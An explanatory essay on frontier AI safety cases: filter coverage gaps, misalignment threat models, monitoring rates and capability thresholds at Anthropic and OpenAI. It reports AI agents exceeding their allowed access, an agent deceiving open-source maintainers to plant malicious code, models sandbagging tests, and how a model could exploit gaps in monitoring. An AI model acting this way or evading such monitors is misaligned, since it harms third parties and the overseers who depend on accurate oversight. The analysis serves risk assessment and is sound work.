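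The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and stopped the recording of conversations that the filters would have flagged, so nobody received a warning. The filters and their records could fail together, like the three alarms at Buncefield that relied on one gauge.

Anthropic later had a model search all the messages people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and almost all the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 test conversations chosen at random, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

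The lack of misuse is some evidence that dangerous users are rare. If the review missed nothing, the calculation used earlier for reactor-years gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 17,000 such contractors would misuse the access. But that figure describes people who had taken a job rating answers and presumably didn't know that the filters were off. An attacker who learned of the gap would have had a reason to apply, and Anthropic acknowledges that they could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

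The gap also undermined an earlier assessment. In its February report, Anthropic had rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", relying partly on the filters and on its vetting of users who were exempt from them. It hadn't considered the risk from the feedback platforms. It has now changed the rating for that period to "low" and thinks it more likely that similar faults exist.

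People could get past Anthropic's filters without defeating them, because the filters were not running everywhere. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways to trick its filters, which can show how well a filter resists attack where it is running, but not whether any traffic is unfiltered. thezvi suspects that someone who claims to have beaten the filters may well have found a route without them. The average share of dangerous requests blocked can hide this problem. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but is missing from 5% of the traffic. If dangerous requests were spread evenly, about 6% would get through, but an attacker who knew which route had no filter could get every request through.

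Under the EPA's worst-case rule, which counts only passive safeguards, a developer could not count a filter. Ignoring filters is sensible when estimating how much harm a model could do. If developers also ignored them when estimating how likely the harm was, a filtered service would look as dangerous as published weights, and developers would have less reason to build good filters. A developer can fairly count a filter as making an attack less likely if it has evidence that the filter is hard to defeat and runs on every route to the model. To check that it runs on every route, the developer could regularly send harmless test requests through each one, including those for staff and contractors, and confirm that the filter blocks and records them.

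## Choosing what to assume about the model's own aims

A model can also cause harm without an attacker. Developers let models write code, run experiments and operate computers for hours with little supervision, and a model could use that access in ways its developer never intended. Researchers call a model misaligned if it acts, or is disposed to act, in ways that its developer and most other people would object to. Nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its weights, so an assessor has to assume what those aims are.

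### Two starting assumptions

The worst case is a model that pursues harmful aims and hides them. It would behave well whenever it suspected it was being watched, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it was safe. A safety case that starts from this assumption has to show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, either because it lacks the ability or because monitoring, restricted permissions and human review would stop it. The developer has to test those safeguards against a model that is trying to get past them.

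A developer can instead assume a credible case, which includes only the misbehaviour it has evidence for. If a model sometimes works around a restriction to finish a task, the developer assumes this behaviour in its safety case and estimates the harm it would cause. Under this approach, good behaviour in tests counts in the model's favour, but the developer has to show that the tests would have revealed worse aims if the model had any.

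Suppose a model repairs a bug in the software that monitors it. Under the worst-case assumption, a reviewer must check the repair for a deliberately hidden flaw, even if the model has never planted one. Under the evidence-based assumption, the reviewer can concentrate on faults the model has shown before, such as claiming to have run a test that it never ran.

The worst-case assumption is burdensome. A company whose models write most of its code would lose much of the benefit if people had to check every line as though an enemy had written it. If the assessor also assumed unlimited ability, no safeguard would be good enough, just as planning for the worst conceivable accident would have ruled out almost every reactor site. An assessor who assumes hostile aims therefore still needs a credible estimate of what the model can do. The evidence-based assumption is less burdensome, but it fails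 when a model is good at hiding its aims, which is when the danger is greatest.

Anthropic's reports on misalignment start mainly from the evidence, then argue that a model with worse aims couldn't have hidden them.

### Anthropic's reports before August 2026

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. The report assessed the danger from the models themselves, while the policy had mainly addressed misuse by people. Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, but less sure that it would never take a harmful one-off action. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its conclusion to cover some future models too, within stated limits.

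In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a full argument about misalignment only after a model crossed a capability threshold for AI research. The company judged that month that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, according to its running log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2023). But it was finding this increasingly hard to establish with confidence, so it had committed to include this argument in reports on its most capable new models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

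Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that experience with earlier models and with training gave little reason to expect Opus 4.6 to have dangerous goals, and that tests had found none. It also claimed that the model wasn't capable of undermining those tests, and that it had limited ability to carry out long tasks or to reason without writing its reasoning down.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed how likely Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, was to attempt harm and how likely an attempt was to succeed. Anthropic gave less weight to experience with earlier models because the jump in ability was larger than usual. It had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic didn't think the errors posed significant risks yet, but thought the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

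| Assessment | Main model | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

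The scope of the assessment also changed. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of catastrophe. In April it excluded "honest mistakes", and the August report does too, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. The ratings before and after April therefore don't measure quite the same risk.

### The eight pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that only Anthropic uses. It describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe:

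1. The model holds back its effort across safety research in general, which researchers call sandbagging.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It plants hidden weaknesses in code for a later misaligned model to use.
4. It corrupts the training data of later models.
5. It copies its own weights to outside computers and operates there on its own.
6. It keeps running inside the company without permission or supervision.
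7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Most of these do little direct damage, but they could make a later disaster more likely. In February and April, Anthropic's example of this effect was an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. If that likelihood were 2%, the model's actions would have to raise it to at least 3%.

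### The August formula

The quantity Anthropic wants to estimate is the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment, after safeguards have prevented what they can. It splits this total into three parts. With one letter for each part,

R = C + O + E

Here R is the total harm. C is the harm from unintended misalignment through the eight pathways, and O is the harm from unintended misalignment through any other route. E is the harm from misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately put into the model.

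Anthropic then divides the covered harm by whether anyone has reason to think the misalignment exists, and by how widely it appears:

C = K + W + N

K comes from known misalignment. W comes from unknown misalignment that is severe and widespread, appearing in such a broad range of situations that training or testing would probably reveal it. N comes from unknown misalignment that is severe but narrow, appearing only in conditions that tests could plausibly miss. Misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

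Each of K, W and N is the product of three quantities, which gives the full formula:

R = (p_K × h_K × f_K) + (p_W × h_W × f_W) + (p_N × h_N × f_N) + O + E

For each kind of misalignment, p is the probability that it occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and f is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Suppose a narrow kind of misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring and would do 1,000 units of harm, of which safeguards would prevent 80%. It contributes 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 2 units of expected harm.

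Anthropic supports its estimates with these claims:

| Part of the risk | Probability and harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment (K) | It occurs, but the expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe, widespread (W) | Very unlikely to occur | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe, narrow (N) | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophe |
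| Outside the eight pathways (O) | The threat modelling is sufficient | No separate claim |
| Deliberately engineered (E) | Risk is low | No separate claim |

thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition. It helps a reader find which estimate to dispute, but it can't make any of them more accurate. Anthropic's estimates are also mostly words, and nobody can multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely".

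### If models can hide what they are doing

The whole argument depends heavily on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, although the formula has no term for this claim. Covert capabilities are the abilities a model would need to plan and carry out harm without its overseers noticing. They include reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of written reasoning, disguising actions and choosing the right moment to act. In Anthropic's tests, its models were poor at these.

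A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, and that the tests would reveal such aims 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it has harmful aims falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If the model is good at hiding, so that the tests would catch it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to

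(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9.1%

The same ability would help a model get past monitors after release. Suppose Anthropic estimates a 0.1% chance of some kind of misalignment and expects 10% of the harm to get past its safeguards. If the true figures for a model that hides well are 1% and 90%, the risk is 90 times the estimate. Both errors have the same cause, so they can occur together and multiply, much as a reactor's safety layers can fail together.

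Anthropic acknowledges both problems. The first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and thezvi points out that Anthropic also accepts that many of its other claims would then fail. thezvi thinks Anthropic's belief about these capabilities is probably correct for now, but notes that the evidence comes from tests, and a model that could hide its abilities might deliberately do badly on them.

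Four lines of evidence support the claim that widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic has seen none in earlier models, has studied models it deliberately trained to be misaligned, has examined its own training process, and has tested the current models. It says each line alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The four lines together justify "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent, but the record of earlier models and the current tests both depend on models not hiding their aims.

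The deliberately misaligned models provide more independent evidence, since researchers already know what is wrong with them. In April, Anthropic reported that small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce consistent or subtle misalignment. But that work used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview's much greater capability significantly limited its confidence that the result would apply to that model.

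If a model suspects it is being tested, the test provides weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently elsewhere. One limitation Anthropic lists for its August argument is that its models may have this suspicion more often than the company believes.

### How much the monitors would catch

Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe from inside the company, that some attempts would happen in monitored settings, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. The strength of this argument depends on how much the monitors check. One monitor checks all output from the most common agent tools that includes extended reasoning. A more thorough monitor, which also receives the model's instructions, checks 25% of the potentially harmful actions in common coding tools. rud.is reports that this second monitor checks only 0.2% of other internal traffic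 in which models use tools.

If the thorough monitor sampled each action independently at the 25% rate, it would have a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten harmful actions. At the 0.2% rate, the chance would be only 2% for ten harmful actions and 18% for 100. The monitor would also have to recognise the harm in what it read.

A model that knew the sampling rates could choose the lightly monitored route. thezvi quotes Anthropic admitting that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the monitoring, and that there are simple ways to disable it. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, neither mentioned these weaknesses. That is reassuring if the models answered as well as they could, which again assumes they don't hide their abilities.

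thezvi also rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to contain widespread unknown misalignment. Such misalignment would already have escaped detection in training, testing and use, so it is hard to see why the same methods would catch it in time. Anthropic's wording is cautious here, and its argument relies mainly on this kind of misalignment being very unlikely.

Anthropic could publish a second rating for the case where the model has strong covert capabilities. This would show which safeguards still work when an important assumption fails, as the European stress tests did for nuclear reactors.

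### Why the rating rose

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", mainly because of an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. It had deliberately given the models internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but in nine of its 43 runs it took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

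rud.is describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to slip a malicious program into a real open-source project that it had mistaken for its target. The agent opened accounts through Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, and hid the program inside a genuine bug fix. It then used a second account to make the change look approved.

The incident is strong evidence that a model may do serious harm while pursuing a task someone gave it. It is weaker evidence of covert capabilities in Anthropic's sense because, although the agent tried to deceive the people running the project, AISI could still see what it had done.

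Anthropic hadn't read the transcripts when it published the August report. The Next Web quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, so raising the rating was a precaution. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's point about mistaken arguments supports this decision, because a surprising incident makes it more likely that the argument is flawed, even if nobody has found the error.

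thezvi disagrees that the arguments ever supported "very low". Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. thezvi would personally lean towards "medium", but adds that nobody seems to have strictly defined these labels. They are easy to confuse even inside the company. In June, Anthropic had to correct its summary of the risk from Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low", because it didn't match the detailed assessment.

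METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. This kind of review can more easily find gaps in the report's reasoning than errors in its evidence.

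In November Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as "low" too.

### Harm outside the eight pathways

The term O in the formula serves the same purpose as the row for "other" scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list. Anthropic argues that O can be treated as small because it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and the pathways cover the important possibilities. In April, it called a shorter list of six pathways "sufficiently representative" of the risks it meant to cover. That list left out harm through other developers and governments because Mythos Preview wasn't on general release.

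thezvi considers the list useful and necessary but not sufficient. Anthropic chose eight dangers and then worked out how to deal with each, so its success with those eight is poor evidence about a ninth. A fairer test would be to design the safeguards first, then see how they cope with dangers that their designers hadn't considered. Chemical plants have had accidents outside their lists too, despite more settled methods for making them.

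The AISI incident involved an attack on an ordinary open-source project, which isn't among the eight listed pathways, yet it caused Anthropic to raise the rating. Anthropic can fairly reply that the report covers only catastrophic harm and that this attack, while serious, was far below that scale. But a model that attacks the wrong target during an exercise might do the same where the consequences are much worse.

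Some safeguards don't depend on the list. Anthropic's monitors also look for deception, deliberate sabotage of a task, weakened security and attempts to avoid observation, whatever the purpose. thezvi would also flag anything that a monitor can't explain, which would produce more false alarms but give staff a chance to find a danger that nobody had described in advance.

Excluding honest mistakes leaves another gap. rud.is recounts an internal incident in which old instructions led an agent to launch helper agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own, which would make the deletion a mistake, though one as harmful as a deliberate deletion. The agents were not monitored, so there is no record to check.

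thezvi makes a similar objection about failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Much of the damage was incidental, and it included corruption of OpenAI's own training process. Anthropic's threat model partly answers this, because it covers harmful side effects of a misaligned action even if the model didn't intend them. It doesn't cover a careless action by a model with acceptable aims.

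The argument that engineered misalignment is a low risk has a similar weakness. Anthropic argues that tampering with a model unnoticed would be hard, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. But as thezvi points out, someone could tamper with a model for a limited purpose and cause far more harm than they intended.

### When finding nothing is good evidence

Much of Anthropic's argument takes the form "if this were happening, we would have seen signs of it". This reasoning is sound if someone looked in the right place with a working method. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters had already shown that a lack of alerts can mean the monitoring was not turned on.

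In another example, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during Anthropic's own hacking tests, though the instructions had described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August.

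The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that one April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the office questioned whether Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. thezvi raises the same doubt about the August report, which relies on Anthropic noticing if its models misbehave.

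These models didn't hide what they did, and they left transcripts that anyone at Anthropic could have read, so the incidents show a failure to check rather than a strong ability to act covertly. That is still a problem for the formula, because the share of harm that safeguards prevent depends on how quickly somebody notices the behavior.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the earlier lack of reports, because the search was broad and found the known cases. But it looked for unauthorised access to outside systems, so it can't rule out a model that quietly does poor safety research. It also relied on one Claude model to judge the work of others, which would be a weak check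 if they shared hidden aims.

Anthropic admits that even a long period of good behaviour might not be conclusive. In April it wrote that a model could in principle decide that getting caught was too great a risk, and do nothing suspicious for many months after release. It thought this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because their limited ability to act covertly would have led to earlier failures that exposed them. The August report lists another limitation, which is that abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. thezvi expects such changes, since a more capable model may recognise that an early attempt would fail and wait for a better chance.

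## Turning the chosen scenarios into thresholds and a safety case

A developer that has chosen its scenarios still has to find out whether a particular model makes any of them possible. It can't test this by staging a biological attack, for example, so it identifies the step at which people now fail, states the ability that would get them past it, chooses tasks that stand in for that ability, and sets a score at which it will act.

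### From a scenario to a score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public report on its tests of a model released in September, follows these steps for biology. In one scenario, a novice with basic technical training tries to make a known pathogen. OpenAI believes one of the main obstacles is laboratory work, because experiments go wrong in ways that only people with hands-on experience can diagnose. It uses four sets of troubleshooting questions as a proxy for that experience. On three of them, OpenAI sets the threshold at roughly the score that beats four-fifths of experts. On the fourth, a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, it uses the score experts would get if they all gave the most common expert answer to each question.

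| Test | Level | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to build in a margin, since a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. This decides the result of the hands-on test. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, which is below the level, but it declined to fully answer another 16, and counting those puts it above. Astra therefore exceeded three of the four levels, and OpenAI treats it as having reached the High threshold for biology. The company calls this a precaution because studies of people working in real laboratories might still change the conclusion.

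Stand-in tasks can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. In one OpenAI test, meant to show whether a model could help experts design new pathogens, the model had to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of OpenAI's models inferred the number from a variable in the test software whose name included "single_true". Another test scored the model's DNA designs against the predictions of other software, so a model could have done well by learning that software's mistakes. OpenAI has replaced both tests with three that use unpublished laboratory results, and it set their thresholds with help from a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all of these thresholds.

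### Deciding how much risk to accept

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, specifies how much harm is acceptable and at what likelihood. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that AI companies had capability thresholds but no clear risk thresholds. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

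Suppose a government will accept an extra one-in-1,000 chance per year of a serious biological attack, and experts expect five groups a year to attempt one with a model's help. The model may then add to each attempt's chance of success by at most

0.001 / 5 = 1/5,000

The developer would set its capability threshold at the amount of laboratory help that evaluators think would push a group past this figure. If experts expect 50 groups, the figure falls to one in 50,000, so the threshold has to be lower.

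Setting the acceptable risk first makes it harder for a developer to decide its test results are acceptable after seeing them. But it also gives the developer a reason to produce low estimates, and Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

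A capability threshold that is not based on a risk threshold is easier to check but harder to justify. Anyone with the test can see whether a model beats four-fifths of experts at troubleshooting. That result doesn't show how many more attacks would follow, or whether the threshold should have been set at half of experts instead.

### One branch of the 2024 cyber template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through the steps for hacking when developers could still argue that their models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. This is an "inability" argument, which claims that the model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards. One branch of the template runs like this, with each claim resting on those below it:

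1. Releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattack.
2. It creates no such risk through conventional attacks, meaning ones that resemble known attacks.
3. The model can't make a technical non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.
4. It can't do so on two sets of practice puzzles, one about finding flaws and one about exploiting them.
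5. In a particular test on those puzzles, it scored no higher than an apprentice would.
6. The evaluators brought out as much of its ability as the scenario required.

The puzzles are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. A computer can grade them instantly. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model. Testing real people is the best way to find out, but volunteers may not try as hard as attackers would.

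Developers choose their scenarios in the third claim. Goemans and colleagues describe a scenario by its attacker, method and target, and want developers to test at least the "easiest" scenarios, which need the least sophisticated abilities. They argue that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to be of high concern in other scenarios. This saves a lot of testing, but the argument doesn't always hold, because a novice may fail for lack of judgement even with a model that would save an expert months.

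The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model performs poorly on. A state may train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluators don't have. Some attack methods are secret, so a developer may not know to include them.

Novel attacks have a separate branch of the safety case because nobody can list them in advance. In this branch, the developer promises to watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case when it finds one, and take the model offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might occur before the developer responds, and that a developer would have strong reasons not to withdraw its product.

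### What has replaced the template's assumptions

OpenAI can't make an inability argument about hacking for Astra. It has retired its capture-the-flag test because recent models did too well for the scores to be informative. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in software that runs code from web pages, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspects that training data inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one to break in.

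OpenAI therefore added a test made from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. It also had experts run the model against a widely used browser and an operating system, and told them to supervise it but not advise it. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some of the usual defences, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took 12 more hours.

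Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging in tests. OpenAI has since instructed Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught the sandbagging on less than 11% of the questions where it occurred, compared with nearly all for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't find Astra hiding its sandbagging without being told to, but the result still weakens the evidence from tests with reassuringly low scores, such as those on designing new pathogens. Sandbagging can't account for the hacking results, because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser.

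The template also concerned people who use a model to carry out attacks. OpenAI now plans for the possibility that a model will attack without anyone asking it to, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test.

These changes have moved the starting point from the easiest scenarios to catastrophic ones. An inability argument can start from the easiest scenario because failure there suggests the model would fail in the others too, but success there doesn't show where the model's abilities stop. For Astra, OpenAI starts from three catastrophic scenarios and has to show that its safeguards would stop them. The scenarios are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

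### Which risks get a threshold

Companies give thresholds to only some of the dangers they can think of. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it meets all of these criteria:

| Criterion | What OpenAI must be able to show | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A chain of causes from the AI ability to severe harm | Harms whose path nobody has traced |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Harms nobody knows how to test for |
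| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An attack that kills 500 people |
| Net new | Nobody could do this at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Crimes that were already as easy |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly undo it | Slow harms that society can still correct |

Biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. If a dangerous ability doesn't meet them all, OpenAI can make it a "research category", for which it develops threat models and tests but usually sets no threshold.

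Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which OpenAI credits as an influence on its criteria, starts from the outcomes to be prevented. It describes scenarios that could lead to each outcome and tests whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This keeps the focus on harm rather than on abilities that are easy to test. The word "uniquely" is a weakness, because if several companies release similar models, each can say that an attacker could have used another company's. OpenAI's "net new" criterion avoids this problem by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, so a danger still counts as new even if a rival has recently released a similar model.

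Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). It also reviews one before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas to catch less extreme risks sooner.

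One of Google DeepMind's critical levels covers harmful manipulation, meaning models that could be misused to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI dropped manipulation from its framework in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Cyberattacks are one of OpenAI's three tracked risks, but Anthropic left them out of the core threat models in its August 2026 report. thezvi finds the omission odd but understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough.

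### Whether the filters drop what is least understood

Critics can object that requiring risks to be "plausible" and "measurable" favours familiar dangers. The first requirement is milder, since OpenAI asks only for an identifiable chain of causes, not evidence that the harm is likely. The second is harder to defend as a way of choosing scenarios, because whether a good test exists depends on the state of the science, not the size of the danger.

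OpenAI said that persuasion risks, for example, didn't fit its criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi finds this explanation unconvincing, accepting that much of the response has to come from society but arguing that OpenAI is still responsible for its share. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold shows that a company can at least write one, but not that the company's tests for manipulation are any good.

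OpenAI's treatment of autonomy is a better test of the objection. In the same revision, it moved a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, and its ability to survive and copy itself, from its tracked risks to its research categories. It did so because it thought the threat models were not yet mature. The Hugging Face break-in followed little more than a year later. OpenAI had a threshold for hacking ability but none for whether a model would use that ability without being asked.

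The research categories still had some effect. The framework required a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model had High abilities in a tracked area. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring before the break-in focused on the work it thought riskiest and didn't cover every run in which models used tools. OpenAI now wants an approach that goes beyond its current framework.

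There are still good reasons for the filters. A promise to act at a threshold means little if nobody can tell when a model has reached it, because the developer can always say that it hasn't. A long list of vague dangers would also take staff away from the few that could kill thousands. Developers can therefore reasonably limit thresholds to dangers they can measure, but they shouldn't leave a scenario out of the safety case just because they can't measure it. Monitoring, limited permissions and the ability to stop a model can protect against dangers that nobody can yet measure, much as portable pumps can help a reactor regardless of why it lost power.

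### What the law requires companies to cover

Since 2025, companies have also had to consider scenarios that legislators chose. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, define measurable risk tiers, and include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI wrote a separate document to meet these rules. When it announced the document in May 2026, it said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for its most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

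| | Preparedness Framework | Framework for the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A plausible chain of causes | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Manipulation | Not tracked | Covered, but the approach is exploratory |

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of that size in a wider definition of severe harm. The California act counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards the 50. An attack that killed 500 people would meet the act's threshold but would be too small to pass OpenAI's own filter.

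"Foreseeable" is a credible-case test, like the "reasonably foreseeable" effects in American environmental reviews, and is just as open to dispute. Because the figure applies to a single incident, a thousand separate attacks costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage without any of them reaching it. A plant's rare accidents can likewise each fall below a cut-off and still add up.

OpenAI put manipulation back on its list because the European Code names it as one of four risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none yet for manipulation. It argues that watching for influence campaigns after release works better than testing a model beforehand. That may be true of campaigns on its own service, but not of those that use published weights.

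OpenAI also has to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This could be the most useful of the duties, because it makes a developer decide in advance what would change its mind.

### Acting when a danger can't be ruled out

Test results show only the minimum a model can do. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 60 points and its model scores 50, but evaluators think better tools or longer runs might raise the score by as much as 15. If the developer went by the score alone, it would do nothing. Under a precautionary trigger, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold, because the model might reach 65 and nobody can show that it would stay below 60. Astra's High rating in biology comes from this kind of reasoning.

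OpenAI applied the trigger to hacking in August. A model reaches its Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given a general instruction. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra had done well enough in early tests that the company "cannot rule out" that it had reached this level. OpenAI tightened security around the model, paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing.

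The trigger gave OpenAI several weeks to prepare before it was sure that the model met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had reached that conclusion by 1 September.

The evidence for that conclusion was mixed. OpenAI's experts had watched Astra break into a browser and take full control of an operating system. Irregular, an outside testing company, saw it solve 86 of 226 hacking challenges but never defeat a fully hardened target. When test results conflict like this, the successes should count for more, because a failure may only mean the testers needed more time or better tools.

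### What OpenAI did before releasing Astra

The 2025 framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI describes only a partial pause. It stopped some training for two weeks, but it links that pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. In mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, while others continued under the new controls. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Because it was writing the new standards as it went, outsiders can't easily tell whether it kept to the framework's wording.

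Astra had several safeguards when it was released on 3 September. OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful hacking requests, and it refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Separate programs check conversations for misuse. Another monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. Within OpenAI, this kind of monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Four private companies looked for ways past the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search found new ways to get Astra's help with attacks, which OpenAI then tried to block.

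OpenAI also released the model in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get it first, and paying customers would get it within days. Only a small group of testers could initially use its most advanced hacking abilities.

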